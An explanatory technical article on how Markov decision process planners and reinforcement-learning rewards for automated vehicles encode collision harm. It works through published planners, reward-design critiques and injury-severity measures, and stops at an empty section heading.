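# Markov decision process planners for ethical choices in automated driving: how harm is encoded in the reward and what it assumes

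## How a Markov decision process chooses a manoeuvre

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of choices, where each choice has partly random results and affects which choices come next. Robotics engineers use MDPs to plan movement, and since at least 2011 some have used them to plan manoeuvres for automated road vehicles. An MDP planner predicts what could follow from braking, steering or accelerating, assigns a number to each predicted outcome, and selects the manoeuvre with the best expected total. Some of the predicted outcomes are crashes, so the designer has to choose numbers for those too, and these choices affect who is harmed.

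### Between the route and the steering wheel

In 1985, Michon divided human driving into three levels. Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, summarises them: strategic processes handle the higher-level thinking, tactical processes govern safe interaction with the surroundings and other vehicles, and operational processes work the controls. Designers of automated vehicles adopted this division. The strategic level picks the route. The tactical level decides how to drive the next few seconds of it, such as whether to pass a parked van now or wait for an oncoming car. The operational level turns the chosen movement into steering and braking.

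MDP planners work at the tactical level. Injury becomes a planning problem there because, as Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, point out, the tactical level has to account for the road users nearby. ("Road user" here means anyone or any vehicle in traffic, including the automated vehicle and its occupants.)

### The parts of the model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor, according to *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of MIT course notes. These parts are easier to follow in a real planner, such as the one in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020).

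A state describes the situation at one moment. De Moura and colleagues use five numbers: the car's two position coordinates, direction, speed and steering angle. An action is a command the planner can give in a state. Each of their fifteen actions combines one of three accelerations (slow down, hold speed, speed up) with one of five steering rates, which range from 40 degrees per second in one direction to 40 in the other.

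The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to the next state s′. In the 2020 planner, the car always carries out the chosen acceleration. It carries out the chosen steering rate with probability 0.8 and each of the two neighbouring rates with probability 0.1. At either end of the steering range, where there is only one neighbouring rate, the probabilities are 0.9 for the chosen rate and 0.1 for its neighbour.

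This is a rather narrow idea of uncertainty. It covers a car that turns more or less than intended, but not a pedestrian who changes her mind, because the state leaves out other road users. The planner gets their future positions from a prediction outside the MDP and treats them as known. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that "Markov" means the state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A designer who leaves out a pedestrian's hesitation implicitly assumes that it makes no difference, or that the outside prediction already accounts for it. Partially observable MDPs (POMDPs) drop the assumption that the planner knows the true state, so the planner acts on probabilities over states instead.

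The reward R(s, a, s′) is the number the planner receives for a transition, and a cost is a negative reward. States and actions can be long lists of measurements, but a reward is always a single number, according to the same textbook chapter. This is probably the most important part of the definition for the ethics of these planners, because the designer has to put lost seconds, a wheel over the centre line and a broken leg on one scale before the planner can add them up.

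A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. MIT offers two interpretations: people prefer money today to the same money next week, or the process might stop at each step with probability 1 − γ. Neither gives an obvious reason to count a crash for less because it is two seconds away.

The horizon is how far ahead the planner calculates, in steps or seconds. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

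### The Bellman equation

Listing every policy and comparing them would take far too long. The Bellman equation gets round this by relating the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. With h steps left:

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · Vₕ₋₁(s′) ],  and V₀(s) = 0

The value of a state is the value of the best action available in it. The value of an action is the average, over all the states it could lead to, of the reward for the transition plus the discounted value of the new state. With no steps left, every state has a value of zero, so the calculation starts at the end. It finds the values with one step left, uses those to find the values with two steps left, and works back to the present. The planner obtains the policy from the same calculation by recording which action gave the maximum in each state.

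De Moura and colleagues print the equation a little differently, with the reward outside the sum, although their reward depends on the next state. Read literally, that leaves it unclear which next state's reward counts. Averaging over the next states, as above, is the standard reading. (MIT's notes also put the reward outside, but there it depends only on the state and the action, so the problem does not arise.)

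### Two steps, worked backwards

In this example, a car is in its own lane, with a pedestrian crossing ahead and another vehicle coming the other way. The car has two steps left and can either brake or swerve. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a published planner.

Braking on the first step carries a penalty of 4 for lost time. It keeps the car in its own lane with probability 0.9; otherwise the car slides into the opposite lane. Swerving on the first step carries a penalty of 1. It puts the car in the opposite lane with probability 0.9; otherwise the car stays in its own lane. On the second step, each action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a collision. Every collision carries a penalty of 100, whoever the car hits. The discount factor γ is 1, so later penalties count in full.

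| State with one step left | Action | If it works (0.9) | If it fails (0.1) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own lane | Brake | Stops short: 0 | Hits the pedestrian: −100 | −10 |
| Own lane | Swerve | Goes round by the opposite lane: −10 | Hits the pedestrian: −100 | −19 |
| Opposite lane | Brake | Stops in the wrong lane: −20 | Hits the oncoming vehicle: −100 | −28 |
| Opposite lane | Swerve back | Regains its own lane: −10 | Hits the oncoming vehicle: −100 | −19 |

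With one step left, then, the own-lane state is worth −10 (brake) and the opposite-lane state −19 (swerve back). Now go back one step:

Brake: −4 + 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−19) = −14.9

Swerve: −1 + 0.9 × (−19) + 0.1 × (−10) = −19.1

The planner brakes. With a horizon of only one step, it would swerve instead, because the immediate reward is −1 for swerving and −4 for braking, and no collision occurs within that step. It would also swerve if the discount factor γ were below about 0.42, because later penalties in the opposite lane would then carry too little weight to prevent it.

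If the car brakes first, the pedestrian faces a 0.09 chance of a collision and the people in the oncoming vehicle face a 0.01 chance. If the car swerves first, those figures are reversed. The total is 0.10 either way, so the 4.2-point difference between the manoeuvres comes entirely from lost time and lane position. Nobody programmed a rule about whether a pedestrian should carry nine times the risk of a driver, but the calculation settles that question through the penalty for a second or two in the wrong lane.

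### Risk without a harm term

The transportation researcher Noah Goodall argued early on, in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics. His example is a driver who crosses the yellow line to give a cyclist more room, which makes the cyclist safer and anyone coming the other way slightly less safe, though usually nothing happens. Goodall answers the objection that good automated vehicles will hardly ever crash by noting that a passenger car at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer eight, and that nobody can reliably predict the surrounding traffic for that long.

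A companion paper, Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), deals with the crash itself. In its example, a bus veers into the automated car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, which is a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus corrects its course and otherwise causes a worse crash than the head-on one. As a primitive starting point, Goodall suggests multiplying the severity of each outcome by its probability and summing the results for each path. This is nearly a one-step MDP. He regards the probabilities as the hard technical part and the severities as the hard moral part. He also notes that human drivers decide on the spot, whereas a programmer fixed the car's logic months or years earlier.

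Evans and colleagues dispute that ordinary driving is full of such choices. They hold that in regular conditions a vehicle can satisfy every road user's claim to safety at once, and that claims compete only when something goes wrong. They are right about nearly every journey if "satisfy" means that the car hits nobody. But if it means that nobody's risk rises for somebody else's benefit, the cyclist on the yellow line is a counterexample on any country road. Later in their chapter, they call for clear constraints on the risk to other road users in all situations, which fits Goodall's view better than their own.

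Goodall's later paper, *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), grants that stylised dilemmas are easy to dismiss as unrealistic. It recommends risk management, with attention to each road user's vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. An MDP accounts for none of these unless the designer writes them into the model.

The 2020 planner applies ethical considerations only in dilemma situations, which are states where it predicts that every available action leads to a collision. Suppose that every outcome in the table above becomes a crash. Both states with one step left are then worth −100 whatever the car does, and the first step compares −104 for braking with −101 for swerving. The car swerves to save three points' worth of time, and nine times out of ten it hits the oncoming vehicle. De Moura and colleagues make this sort of objection to using their ordinary reward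 in a dilemma situation. The reward ignores the moral side of the choice, yet each action imposes a distribution of risk on everyone around, a point for which they cite Goodall.

### The AVEthics project and three places for harm

Their planner came out of AVEthics, a French project that brought together philosophers, roboticists and psychologists. The French National Research Agency funded the project with 149,825 euros for 36 months from September 2016. In *Ethics policy for automated vehicles*, Dogan (2016) described its goal as making recommendations for a "societally acceptable ethics policy" in dilemma situations. Ebru Dogan coordinated the work at Institut VEDECOM, a research institute in Versailles, with partners at Université Pierre et Marie Curie and Université Paris-Sorbonne.

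In the project's first paper, *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, Dogan, Chatila and colleagues proposed giving each kind of entity in traffic a numerical value for the control algorithms to use. They added a special "self" value for the vehicle, arguing that a car with people inside might not follow an ethics of self-sacrifice. The paper on the MDP planner, whose designers say they advocate no specific ethical approach, followed in October 2020. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Evans, de Moura and colleagues, came out the same month and introduced Ethical Valence Theory, in which some road users' claims to safety weigh more than others'.

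The methods in both papers need a measure of harm, an estimate of how badly a given collision would injure one road user. A designer can put this measure in three places.

One place to encode harm is the reward. The collision penalty can depend on whom the car hits and how hard. In the two-step example, doubling the penalty for hitting the pedestrian to 200 lowers the value of braking to −23.9 but that of swerving only to −20.1, so the car swerves. Evans and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding weights for different road users to the reward of the earlier planner. Harm then influences ordinary driving as well as emergencies, but it is also traded off against lost time, so a large enough delay can outweigh it.

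Another approach is to use a separate decision rule for dilemma situations, a formula that chooses an action based on the expected harms to all road users. De Moura and colleagues did this in 2020. Their ordinary reward contains no estimate of injury, and the rule applies only when the planner finds no way to avoid a collision. In the original two-step example, either action usually works, so such a rule would not apply (assuming that a 0.1 chance of a crash does not count as "leading to a collision"), and the pedestrian's figure would stay at 0.09.

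The last is a limit on the policy. Goodall cites Hansson's analysis of radiation protection, in which practice combines a justification for the exposure, an effort to optimise it, and a maximum dose for each individual. A constrained MDP sets a similar maximum by keeping a separately counted cost below a limit while it maximises reward. With a 0.05 cap on the chance of hitting the pedestrian, the car is not allowed to brake first, however much the swerve delays it or takes it out of its lane.

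## What the ordinary driving reward says about collisions

The planner that de Moura and colleagues published in 2020 runs on its ordinary reward for as long as some action avoids a collision, which is nearly all the time. For each transition, the reward adds a performance term, which scores progress along the route, to a consequence term, which covers traffic rules and closeness to other road users:

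R = s_perf + s_conseq,  where s_conseq = s_traf + s_prox

Crashes enter separately, through a single fixed cost.

### Progress, traffic rules and closeness

The performance term is a weighted sum of three measurements:

s_perf = w_lat · q_lat + w_dir · Δθ + w_eta · q_eta

Here q_lat is the car's sideways distance from its planned path, Δθ is the angle between its heading and that path, and q_eta is its estimated time of arrival. When the car is standing still, a fixed penalty replaces the expression, so the car is always penalised for stopping to let a pedestrian cross. In one simulation, pedestrians were crossing ahead of the car, and an oncoming vehicle was too near for the car to go round them. The car slowed down but kept rolling until the way was clear. De Moura and colleagues remark that a human driver would perhaps have stopped. They attribute the car's behaviour to the short horizon.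 The standstill penalty may also have contributed, but they did not test that.

The traffic-code term adds separate penalties for exceeding the speed limit, being in the opposite lane and being on the sidewalk.

The proximity term applies when another road user is predicted to enter a zone around the car. The zone has a margin on each side, and in front it has a margin plus the car's braking distance, so it covers roughly the area where braking in a straight line might no longer be enough. The cost is

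s_prox = c_st + w_v · (u′ − u)

The static part, c_st, is the penalty for having someone in the zone at all. The other part depends on u and u′, the relative velocities along the line between the car and the road user before and after the transition. Relative velocity is negative when they are closing and positive when they are separating. (The paper writes it as Δv, which crash researchers use for something else.) Suppose the car is closing on a pedestrian at 8 m/s. If it brakes and the closing speed falls to 5 m/s, u′ − u is +3 m/s and the penalty shrinks. If it accelerates and the closing speed rises to 10 m/s, u′ − u is −2 m/s and the penalty grows.

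This part of the formula therefore depends on the change in closing speed, not on the closing speed. A car closing at a steady 10 m/s and one closing at a steady 2 m/s both get only c_st, although the faster car has a longer braking distance and so a longer zone. The type of road user makes no difference either, as Evans and colleagues point out in their 2023 revision, so a pedestrian and a lorry in the same position, closing at the same rate, produce the same cost.

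De Moura and colleagues write that the proximity term is "approximately 10 times lower" than the traffic term. This probably means that getting too close to someone is penalised about ten times as heavily as driving in the opposite lane, because neither term is ever positive and the lower of two negative numbers is the larger penalty. The simulations fit this reading, since the car moves into the opposite lane to get round pedestrians. If the proximity penalty were ten times smaller, the planner should sooner pass close to a pedestrian than cross the centre line.

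The stated purpose of this ratio is to avoid trade-offs between traffic violations and possible collisions. A rough calculation, not in the paper, suggests that it works only for short plans. The planner normally looks four transitions ahead. Speeding in the opposite lane is two violations, at 1 point each, so doing it for all four transitions adds up to 8 points. This is less than the 10-point penalty for one transition too close to a pedestrian. Over five transitions, which de Moura and colleagues also tried, the violations add up to 10 points and the two penalties are equal (ignoring discounting). The paper gives no ratio between these penalties and the performance term.

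### One cost for every crash

If a transition ends in a collision, a fixed penalty, c_col, replaces the whole sum. Evans and colleagues describe it as "fixed and equal for every collision", so scraping a wall at walking pace and hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h receive the same penalty. Slowing from 50 to 20 km/h before the impact does not reduce this penalty, although it may have improved the reward in earlier transitions through the proximity term.

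The designers deliberately kept ethical evaluation out of the ordinary driving reward because they did not want it to "pollute" decisions in normal driving. By 2023 they had changed their minds and multiplied the collision cost by a weight for each road user.

The two papers differ slightly on how the planner treats actions that end in a collision. In the 2020 paper, the planner discards them while it iterates the Bellman equation, if another action is available. In the 2023 paper, they stay in the Bellman equation and the planner removes them only when it extracts the policy. The later account makes more sense of the collision cost, c_col, which could hardly influence anything if the planner had already discarded the actions that incur it. In that account, c_col acts indirectly by lowering the value of states from which a crash is hard to escape, so the planner tends to avoid those states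 earlier.

De Moura and colleagues set the weights heuristically and do not report their values. They calibrated the performance weights without considering other road users, so that the car would reach its goal along the planned path. They acknowledge that the car makes a small change of direction, which they call "not illegal but pointless", and that they chose the weights for one specific use case.

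One of their simulations shows how a traffic rule meant to help prevent accidents can cause one. A pedestrian crosses the road diagonally while an oncoming vehicle is close. When planning four transitions ahead, the planner detected the cost of driving on the sidewalk but not the cost of the collision, so the car stayed off the sidewalk and crashed. With five transitions, the car accelerated, went onto the sidewalk and avoided the accident.

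Evans and colleagues suggest fitting the ethical parameters on selected dilemma situations, then using machine learning to estimate the weights from driving datasets. This would be less arbitrary than adjusting the weights by hand. But weights learned from human driving would probably reproduce the recorded drivers' balance between speed and risk, and somebody would still have to decide whether that balance is acceptable.

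### The exchange rate between injury and progress

Any reward that adds up progress and collisions determines how much extra collision risk a given gain in progress can offset. Suppose a collision subtracts 100 points and one manoeuvre earns 3 points more than another by saving time. The two have equal value when the faster one carries 3 percentage points more collision risk. In general, if a collision subtracts C points, a time saving worth c points offsets an extra collision probability of c/C. Raising C to 1,000 reduces the 3 percentage points to 0.3. No finite penalty reduces it to zero, and an infinite penalty gives every action on a real road the same value, because every action carries some crash risk.

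The 2020 planner partly avoids this problem because it removes colliding actions from the policy whenever it has an alternative. But it only removes actions that it predicts will cause a collision. It still uses the reward sum to evaluate passing close to people or entering a state from which a later crash is likely.

Some designers multiply the terms instead. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The reward for each moment is the product of scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability. If one score is near zero, high scores elsewhere cannot make up for it, whereas in a sum they can. Multiplying is an advantage within a single moment, but the rewards for successive moments are still added over the whole drive. Because a crash has a finite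 penalty, enough good driving can outweigh the penalty.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) also multiplies most of its terms, and it treats crashes much as the 2020 planner does. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car hits anything or strays more than half a metre outside the drivable area, the whole stretch scores −5, so hitting a cyclist scores the same as driving onto a strip of grass.

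A collision penalty can depend on speed. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, use −C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is the car's own speed in metres per second. The penalty at 10 m/s is therefore twice the penalty at a standstill. They draw C at random between 0 and 1 for each simulated driver to vary the population, so drivers with C near zero receive almost no penalty for a crash. Each waypoint reached earns 0.25, so for a driver with C = 0.5, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s cancels the reward from four waypoints. The crash also ends the drive, so the driver loses any reward it would have earned afterwards.

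### When setting off beats standing still

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, publish the numbers in their reward, which makes the exchange rate easy to work out. Their agent, EthicAR, learned to drive in a simulator that replays recorded traffic from American cities. It receives a one-off reward when a drive ends:

| How the drive ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car arrives | +25 |
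| The car leaves the road | −15 |
| The car hits another vehicle | −10 |
| The car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | −15 |

Suppose a drive ends either in arrival or in hitting a pedestrian, and the chance of hitting the pedestrian is p. Ignoring discounting and the rewards along the way, setting off is worth 25(1 − p) − 15p, or 25 − 40p. Standing still is worth 0, because the speed and progress rewards are both zero when the car is stationary. Setting off therefore has the higher value whenever the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below 62.5%. Li and Okhrin do not make this calculation. They train EthicAR to keep a separate risk cost below a limit, and they intend that limit, rather than the reward, to prevent such driving.

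For hitting another vehicle, the threshold is 25/35, or about 71%. The two thresholds are proportionally closer than the penalties, which are 15 for a pedestrian and 10 for a vehicle, because either crash also forfeits the 25 points for arriving. The full losses are therefore 40 and 35, so hitting the pedestrian is only about 14% worse, although its penalty is 50% larger. Leaving the road carries the same loss as hitting the pedestrian.

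Including the rewards earned along the way would raise the thresholds further. The agent earns up to 0.7 points per time step for holding its desired speed, so in 22 steps at that speed it earns 15.4 points, slightly more than it loses for hitting a pedestrian. If these are the simulator's steps of a tenth of a second, that takes 2.2 seconds.

### A test for any driving reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. One of their eight checks compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone involved would rather leave the car parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate the comparison, seven gave the drive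 that ends in a crash the higher score.

For the next check, they added a drive that arrives safely and looked for the odds at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = q · G(arrives) + (1 − q) · G(crashes)

G is the total reward for a drive and q is the chance of arriving. Knox and colleagues then convert q into a distance per collision. At the point of indifference there are q/(1 − q) successful drives for every crash, plus the half drive that came before the crash. EthicAR's terminal rewards, taken alone, give q = 0.375 for a pedestrian collision. That works out at 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, or one pedestrian collision for every 1.1 route lengths driven. (This is an application of their formula; EthicAR is newer than their study.)

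Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a policy would be acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Their estimate is rough, since it multiplies that age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37 to account for alcohol, but only an enormous error would close a 2,000-fold gap. One of the nine rewards was also for a racing video game. The more serious limitation is that these are research rewards from 2021 or earlier, so they are not evidence about what companies run on public roads.

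A reasonable objection to much larger penalties is that a learning agent drives badly at first, and if crashes are penalized heavily enough, it may correctly learn not to drive at all and then never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

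Huang and colleagues include a method with nearly this problem among their comparisons. Its reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. On the test routes, the car averaged 0.45 km/h, travelled about a metre and a half and never reached its destination. This differs slightly from the case in the objection, because the reward gives nothing for progress and the agent had therefore learned the best possible policy, which is to stand still.

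The test cannot be applied to the 2020 planner because its collision cost and weights are unpublished. Its reward shares two features with those that Knox and colleagues examined. The first is that it was tuned by trial and error. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights until the agent drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues warn that such weights may suit only the situations in which the designer tried them.

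The other habit is rewarding a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of the outcome it is supposed to produce. Knox and colleagues found this in at least 13 of the 19 publications. The sidewalk crash shows how this can fail, and so does their example of a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage moving away from someone who is behaving unpredictably.

They also warn that leaving an outcome out of a reward means being indifferent to it. A single collision penalty leaves out most of what matters in a crash, and they suggest it could be split into separate penalties for harm to people and animals, damage to objects, and repair costs for the car.

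### Training without a penalty for hitting pedestrians

Huang and colleagues tested what happens without even the single penalty. In their system, DriveVLM-RL, a vision-language model (software that interprets images and text together) assesses the danger in a scene during training. The more dangerous the scene, the lower the speed that earns the most reward. The trained car drives without this model.

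The usual version also has a large fixed penalty for collisions. For this test, Huang and colleagues set it to zero and retrained their system alongside two others in a simulated town with 20 each of pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and other vehicles. The drive continued after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, but ended if it hit one of the other vehicles.

Of the two rivals, ChatScene-PPO has a reward for smooth driving, while VLM-RL compares an overhead view of the scene with two fixed sentences, one about a clear road with no car accidents and one about two cars that have collided. The results below are averages over three training runs. "Vulnerable" means pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and each percentage is the share of drives with at least one such collision at the end of training.

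| Method | Collisions with vulnerable road users over all of training | Drives that hit a vulnerable road user | Drives that hit a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 556.0 (± 11.1) | 33% | 81% |
| VLM-RL | 607.7 (± 34.5) | 34% | 17% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 476.3 (± 175.5) | 27% | 23% |

VLM-RL has the best record with vehicles and the worst with vulnerable road users. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its two sentences, which mention only cars. That omission is a plausible explanation, but some of the gap may come from how the test treated collisions. Hitting a vehicle ended the drive, so the car lost all its later rewards, whereas hitting a cyclist brought no penalty.

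The figures don't really support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that their reward gives sufficient guidance without a collision penalty. DriveVLM-RL still hit a vulnerable road user in more than a quarter of its drives at the end of training. Its lead over the other two is also uncertain, because its total varied so much between runs that their averages are within one standard deviation of its own. Huang and colleagues counted these collisions separately only in this test, so there is no matching figure for training with the penalty.

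All three systems drove the same ten test routes after each kind of training. ChatScene-PPO, VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL averaged 0.60, 0.10 and 0.20 collisions per drive when trained with the penalty, and 0.53, 0.13 and 0.20 when trained without it. With only three training runs each, differences this small mean very little, so the penalty seems to have had hardly any effect on how often the trained cars crashed. The penalty was the same for hitting a lamp post as for hitting a cyclist, and the experiment did not test one graded by injury.

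## From a collision to a harm figure for each person

De Moura and colleagues estimate harm in dilemma situations by combining the physics of two objects that collide and stay together with a factor for how easily each type of road user gets hurt.

### Splitting the closing speed between two cars

De Moura and colleagues note that the most popular measure of crash severity is the difference between the two road users' velocities just before impact, or closing speed. They object that it ignores mass and the mechanics of the collision, and start instead from the impulse, the total push a road user receives in the crash. Two colliding cars push on each other equally, so the impulse is the same for both. Dividing it by a car's mass gives the change in that car's velocity, which is its delta-v. The harm to road user k is

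hₖ = cₖ · ‖v_f − vₖ‖

Here vₖ is the road user's velocity before the impact and v_f is the velocity afterwards. The bars mean the size of the difference, so a change of direction counts as well as a change of speed. The vulnerability constant cₖ converts delta-v into harm for that type of road user.

To find v_f, de Moura and colleagues treat both cars as point masses, ignore friction and assume that the two move off together. Conservation of momentum then gives

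mₖvₖ + mₗvₗ = (mₖ + mₗ)v_f

Solving for v_f and subtracting vₖ gives

delta-v of k = mₗ / (mₖ + mₗ) · ‖vₗ − vₖ‖

Each car's delta-v is therefore a share of the closing speed, and the share grows with the mass of the other car. In the simulation, the automated vehicle has a mass of 2,185 kg and the other car 1,145 kg, each including an 80 kg occupant. The lighter car's delta-v is 2,185/3,330 of the closing speed, or about 66%, and the heavier car's is about 34%, so the lighter car's delta-v is 1.91 times as large.

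Suppose the two vehicles collide head-on at 10 m/s each, and the joined wreck moves at 3.1 m/s in the automated vehicle's original direction. The automated vehicle's velocity changes by 6.9 m/s, while the lighter car is pushed backward, a change of 13.1 m/s. The harms in the published results have the same ratio as these velocity changes. For one action that leads to a crash with the other car regardless of how the steering turns out, the harms are 3.64 for the automated vehicle and 6.94 for the other car.

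Real cars bounce apart a little, which makes both delta-vs larger than the formula predicts. A more serious problem is that the formula treats cars as point masses, which have no sides and so cannot scrape past each other. If two cars clip mirrors at 10 m/s each, the formula gives the same delta-vs as for the head-on crash, 6.9 and 13.1 m/s, although both cars would really drive on. In the companion paper on Ethical Valence Theory, Evans and colleagues describe splitting each car's velocity into components perpendicular and parallel to the contact surface. That could distinguish a scrape from a full impact, but the momentum equation that follows still gives both cars the same final velocity.

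### Pedestrians, walls and whatever comes next

Both papers assume that a pedestrian hit by the car takes on the car's velocity and that the car's velocity does not change. The pedestrian's delta-v is then the whole closing speed, and the harm to the car is zero. For an 80 kg pedestrian, the momentum equation gives similar delta-vs, 96.5% of the closing speed for the pedestrian and 3.5% for the car.

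When the car hits a wall, v_f is zero, so the car's delta-v equals its speed before impact. At 10 m/s, the delta-v is therefore 10 m/s, compared with 6.9 m/s in the head-on crash above. By this measure, the people in the automated vehicle are better off hitting an oncoming small car than a wall. The wall has no harm figure, because the formula covers only injury to people.

The calculation covers only the first impact. Evans and colleagues point out that where a pedestrian strikes the bonnet affects how they land on the road, which can reduce or worsen their injuries, but the formula leaves out the landing. It also doesn't account for a crash pushing a car into the next lane. In the 2020 simulation, the automated vehicle brakes and stops after a collision. The harm figure of zero for its occupants therefore assumes that the car hits nothing else, which is optimistic because the car had already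 run out of safe options.

### Expected harm

Because the steering is uncertain, one action can lead to several different collisions. For each road user, the planner multiplies the harm in each possible next state by the probability of that state and adds up the results:

expected harm to k = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · hₖ(s, a, s′)

Evans and colleagues work through an example in which an automated vehicle travelling at 15 m/s can swerve left into a small car, go straight into a pedestrian or swerve right into a wall. If it hits the pedestrian, the harm to the pedestrian is 15.71. If the vehicle chooses to go straight, it does so with probability 0.8, so the pedestrian's expected harm is 12.57. If the vehicle chooses to swerve left, it has a 0.1 chance of going straight by mistake, so the pedestrian's expected harm is 1.57.

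Their table is slightly inconsistent about the probability that swerving left succeeds. Swerving left is at the end of the steering range, so it should succeed with probability 0.9, and the small car's expected harm uses that figure. The automated vehicle's own expected harm uses 0.8, which gives 7.02 instead of 7.89. Hitting the pedestrian is the least harmful choice for the automated vehicle's occupants with either probability, at 2.46.

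Li and Okhrin also multiply harm by a probability of collision in EthicAR, but their probability comes mainly from uncertainty about where the other road users will be, not about how far the car will turn. They then take the highest value over the planned movement instead of adding up the values for successive moments.

### What counts as a serious injury

The vulnerability constant must account for what the momentum equation leaves out, most importantly that a pedestrian isn't protected by a seat belt or bodywork. To set it, the designer needs to know how often people are injured at a given speed, which requires deciding which injuries count.

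De Moura and colleagues based their harm figure on the probability of death. They drew on a 2019 meta-analysis by Hussain and colleagues of impact speed and pedestrian deaths, and a 2010 report by Richards on fatal injuries to pedestrians and car occupants. They chose fatality curves for frontal collisions because these are easier to find than other kinds, but they note that the probability of serious injury would be more informative.

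Evans and colleagues switch to serious injury in the companion paper. They use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades each injury from 0 to 6. A person's highest grade is the Maximum AIS, or MAIS, and "MAIS3+" means at least one injury of grade 3 or above. The European Union uses MAIS3+ as its standard measure of serious road injury.

MAIS3+ is a threshold, so it puts a death and a single grade-3 injury in the same category. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) also use it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, and say they deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a life-long disabling injury. Their reluctance is understandable, but giving both outcomes the same value is itself a judgment. Their planner also gives that value to any grade-3 injury that heals.

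The pedestrian data in the companion paper use a different measure, the Injury Severity Score. It adds the squares of the AIS grades for the three worst-injured body regions, and a pedestrian counts as severely injured if the total is above 9. Evans and colleagues call this stricter than MAIS3+, and it usually is, because a single grade-3 injury scores exactly 9 and so does not count. But three grade-2 injuries in different regions score 12 and do count, although none reaches grade 3. The figures for pedestrians and car occupants are therefore not quite on the same scale.

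Using these definitions, Evans and colleagues put the threshold for severe injury at 6.94 m/s (25 km/h) for a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s (28 km/h) for a car occupant in a frontal crash. The occupant's threshold is the speed at which the probability of a MAIS3+ injury reaches 10%.

### Why every vulnerability constant was 1

In the companion paper, the vulnerability constant comes from the injury probability P:

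c = 1 / (1 − P)

The constant is 1 when there is no risk of serious injury, 1.11 at a 10% risk, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. Evans and colleagues call this method imperfect but adequate for their example.

In the 2020 simulation, de Moura and colleagues set every constant to 1, for pedestrians and cars alike. Their reason is that the speeds were too low to identify a risk on the fatality curves. The car ends up hitting a pedestrian at between 3.1 and 4.5 m/s, or 11 to 16 km/h, depending on the decision rule. Reading the risk as zero does give c = 1 in the companion paper's equation. (The 2020 paper itself describes the constant as proportional to injury probability. Taken literally, that would make it zero, and nobody could come to any harm.)

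But two risks can both be too small to read off a graph and still differ greatly. Suppose that at some speed one pedestrian in 1,000 dies and one driver in 100,000. Both risks would look like zero on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%, yet the pedestrian's is 100 times the driver's. The curves also show only deaths, and a car can break someone's leg at a speed that rarely kills. Setting both constants to 1 assumes that a given delta-v harms a pedestrian as much as someone in a car. The fatality curves cannot justify that assumption, and it affects which manoeuvre the planner selects.

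Better injury data would be of limited help, because 1/(1 − P) barely changes when P is small. If a pedestrian has a 5% risk of serious injury and a driver has 0.5%, the constants are 1.053 and 1.005, so a tenfold difference in risk changes the constant by less than 5%. By contrast, an increase in risk from 90% to 99% raises the constant from 10 to 100. The equation is therefore least sensitive at the low speeds for which the 2020 planner needed it.

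The constants in the companion paper's example seem to be cruder than the equation requires. Dividing the published harms by the corresponding delta-vs (a calculation that uses the 2020 masses and is not in the paper) gives these values:

| Road user | Faster scenario: delta-v, implied constant | Slower scenario: delta-v, implied constant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 14.1 m/s, 1.11 | 5.6 m/s, 1.00 |
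| Small car | 15.2 m/s, 1.11 | 9.8 m/s, 1.11 |
| Automated vehicle, hitting the small car | 7.9 m/s, 1.10 | 5.1 m/s, 1.00 |
| Automated vehicle, hitting the wall | 14.2 m/s, 1.11 | 6.1 m/s, 1.00 |

The constant appears to jump from 1 to about 1.11 once delta-v passes the threshold for severe injury, and then to stay there. Evans and colleagues describe no such jump, but it would follow if they used a probability of 10% for every delta-v above the threshold. A pedestrian hit at 51 km/h would then have the same constant as the driver of the small car. If the threshold for severe injury is 25 km/h, the true risk at twice that speed must be well over 10%.

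### A curve fitted to crash reports

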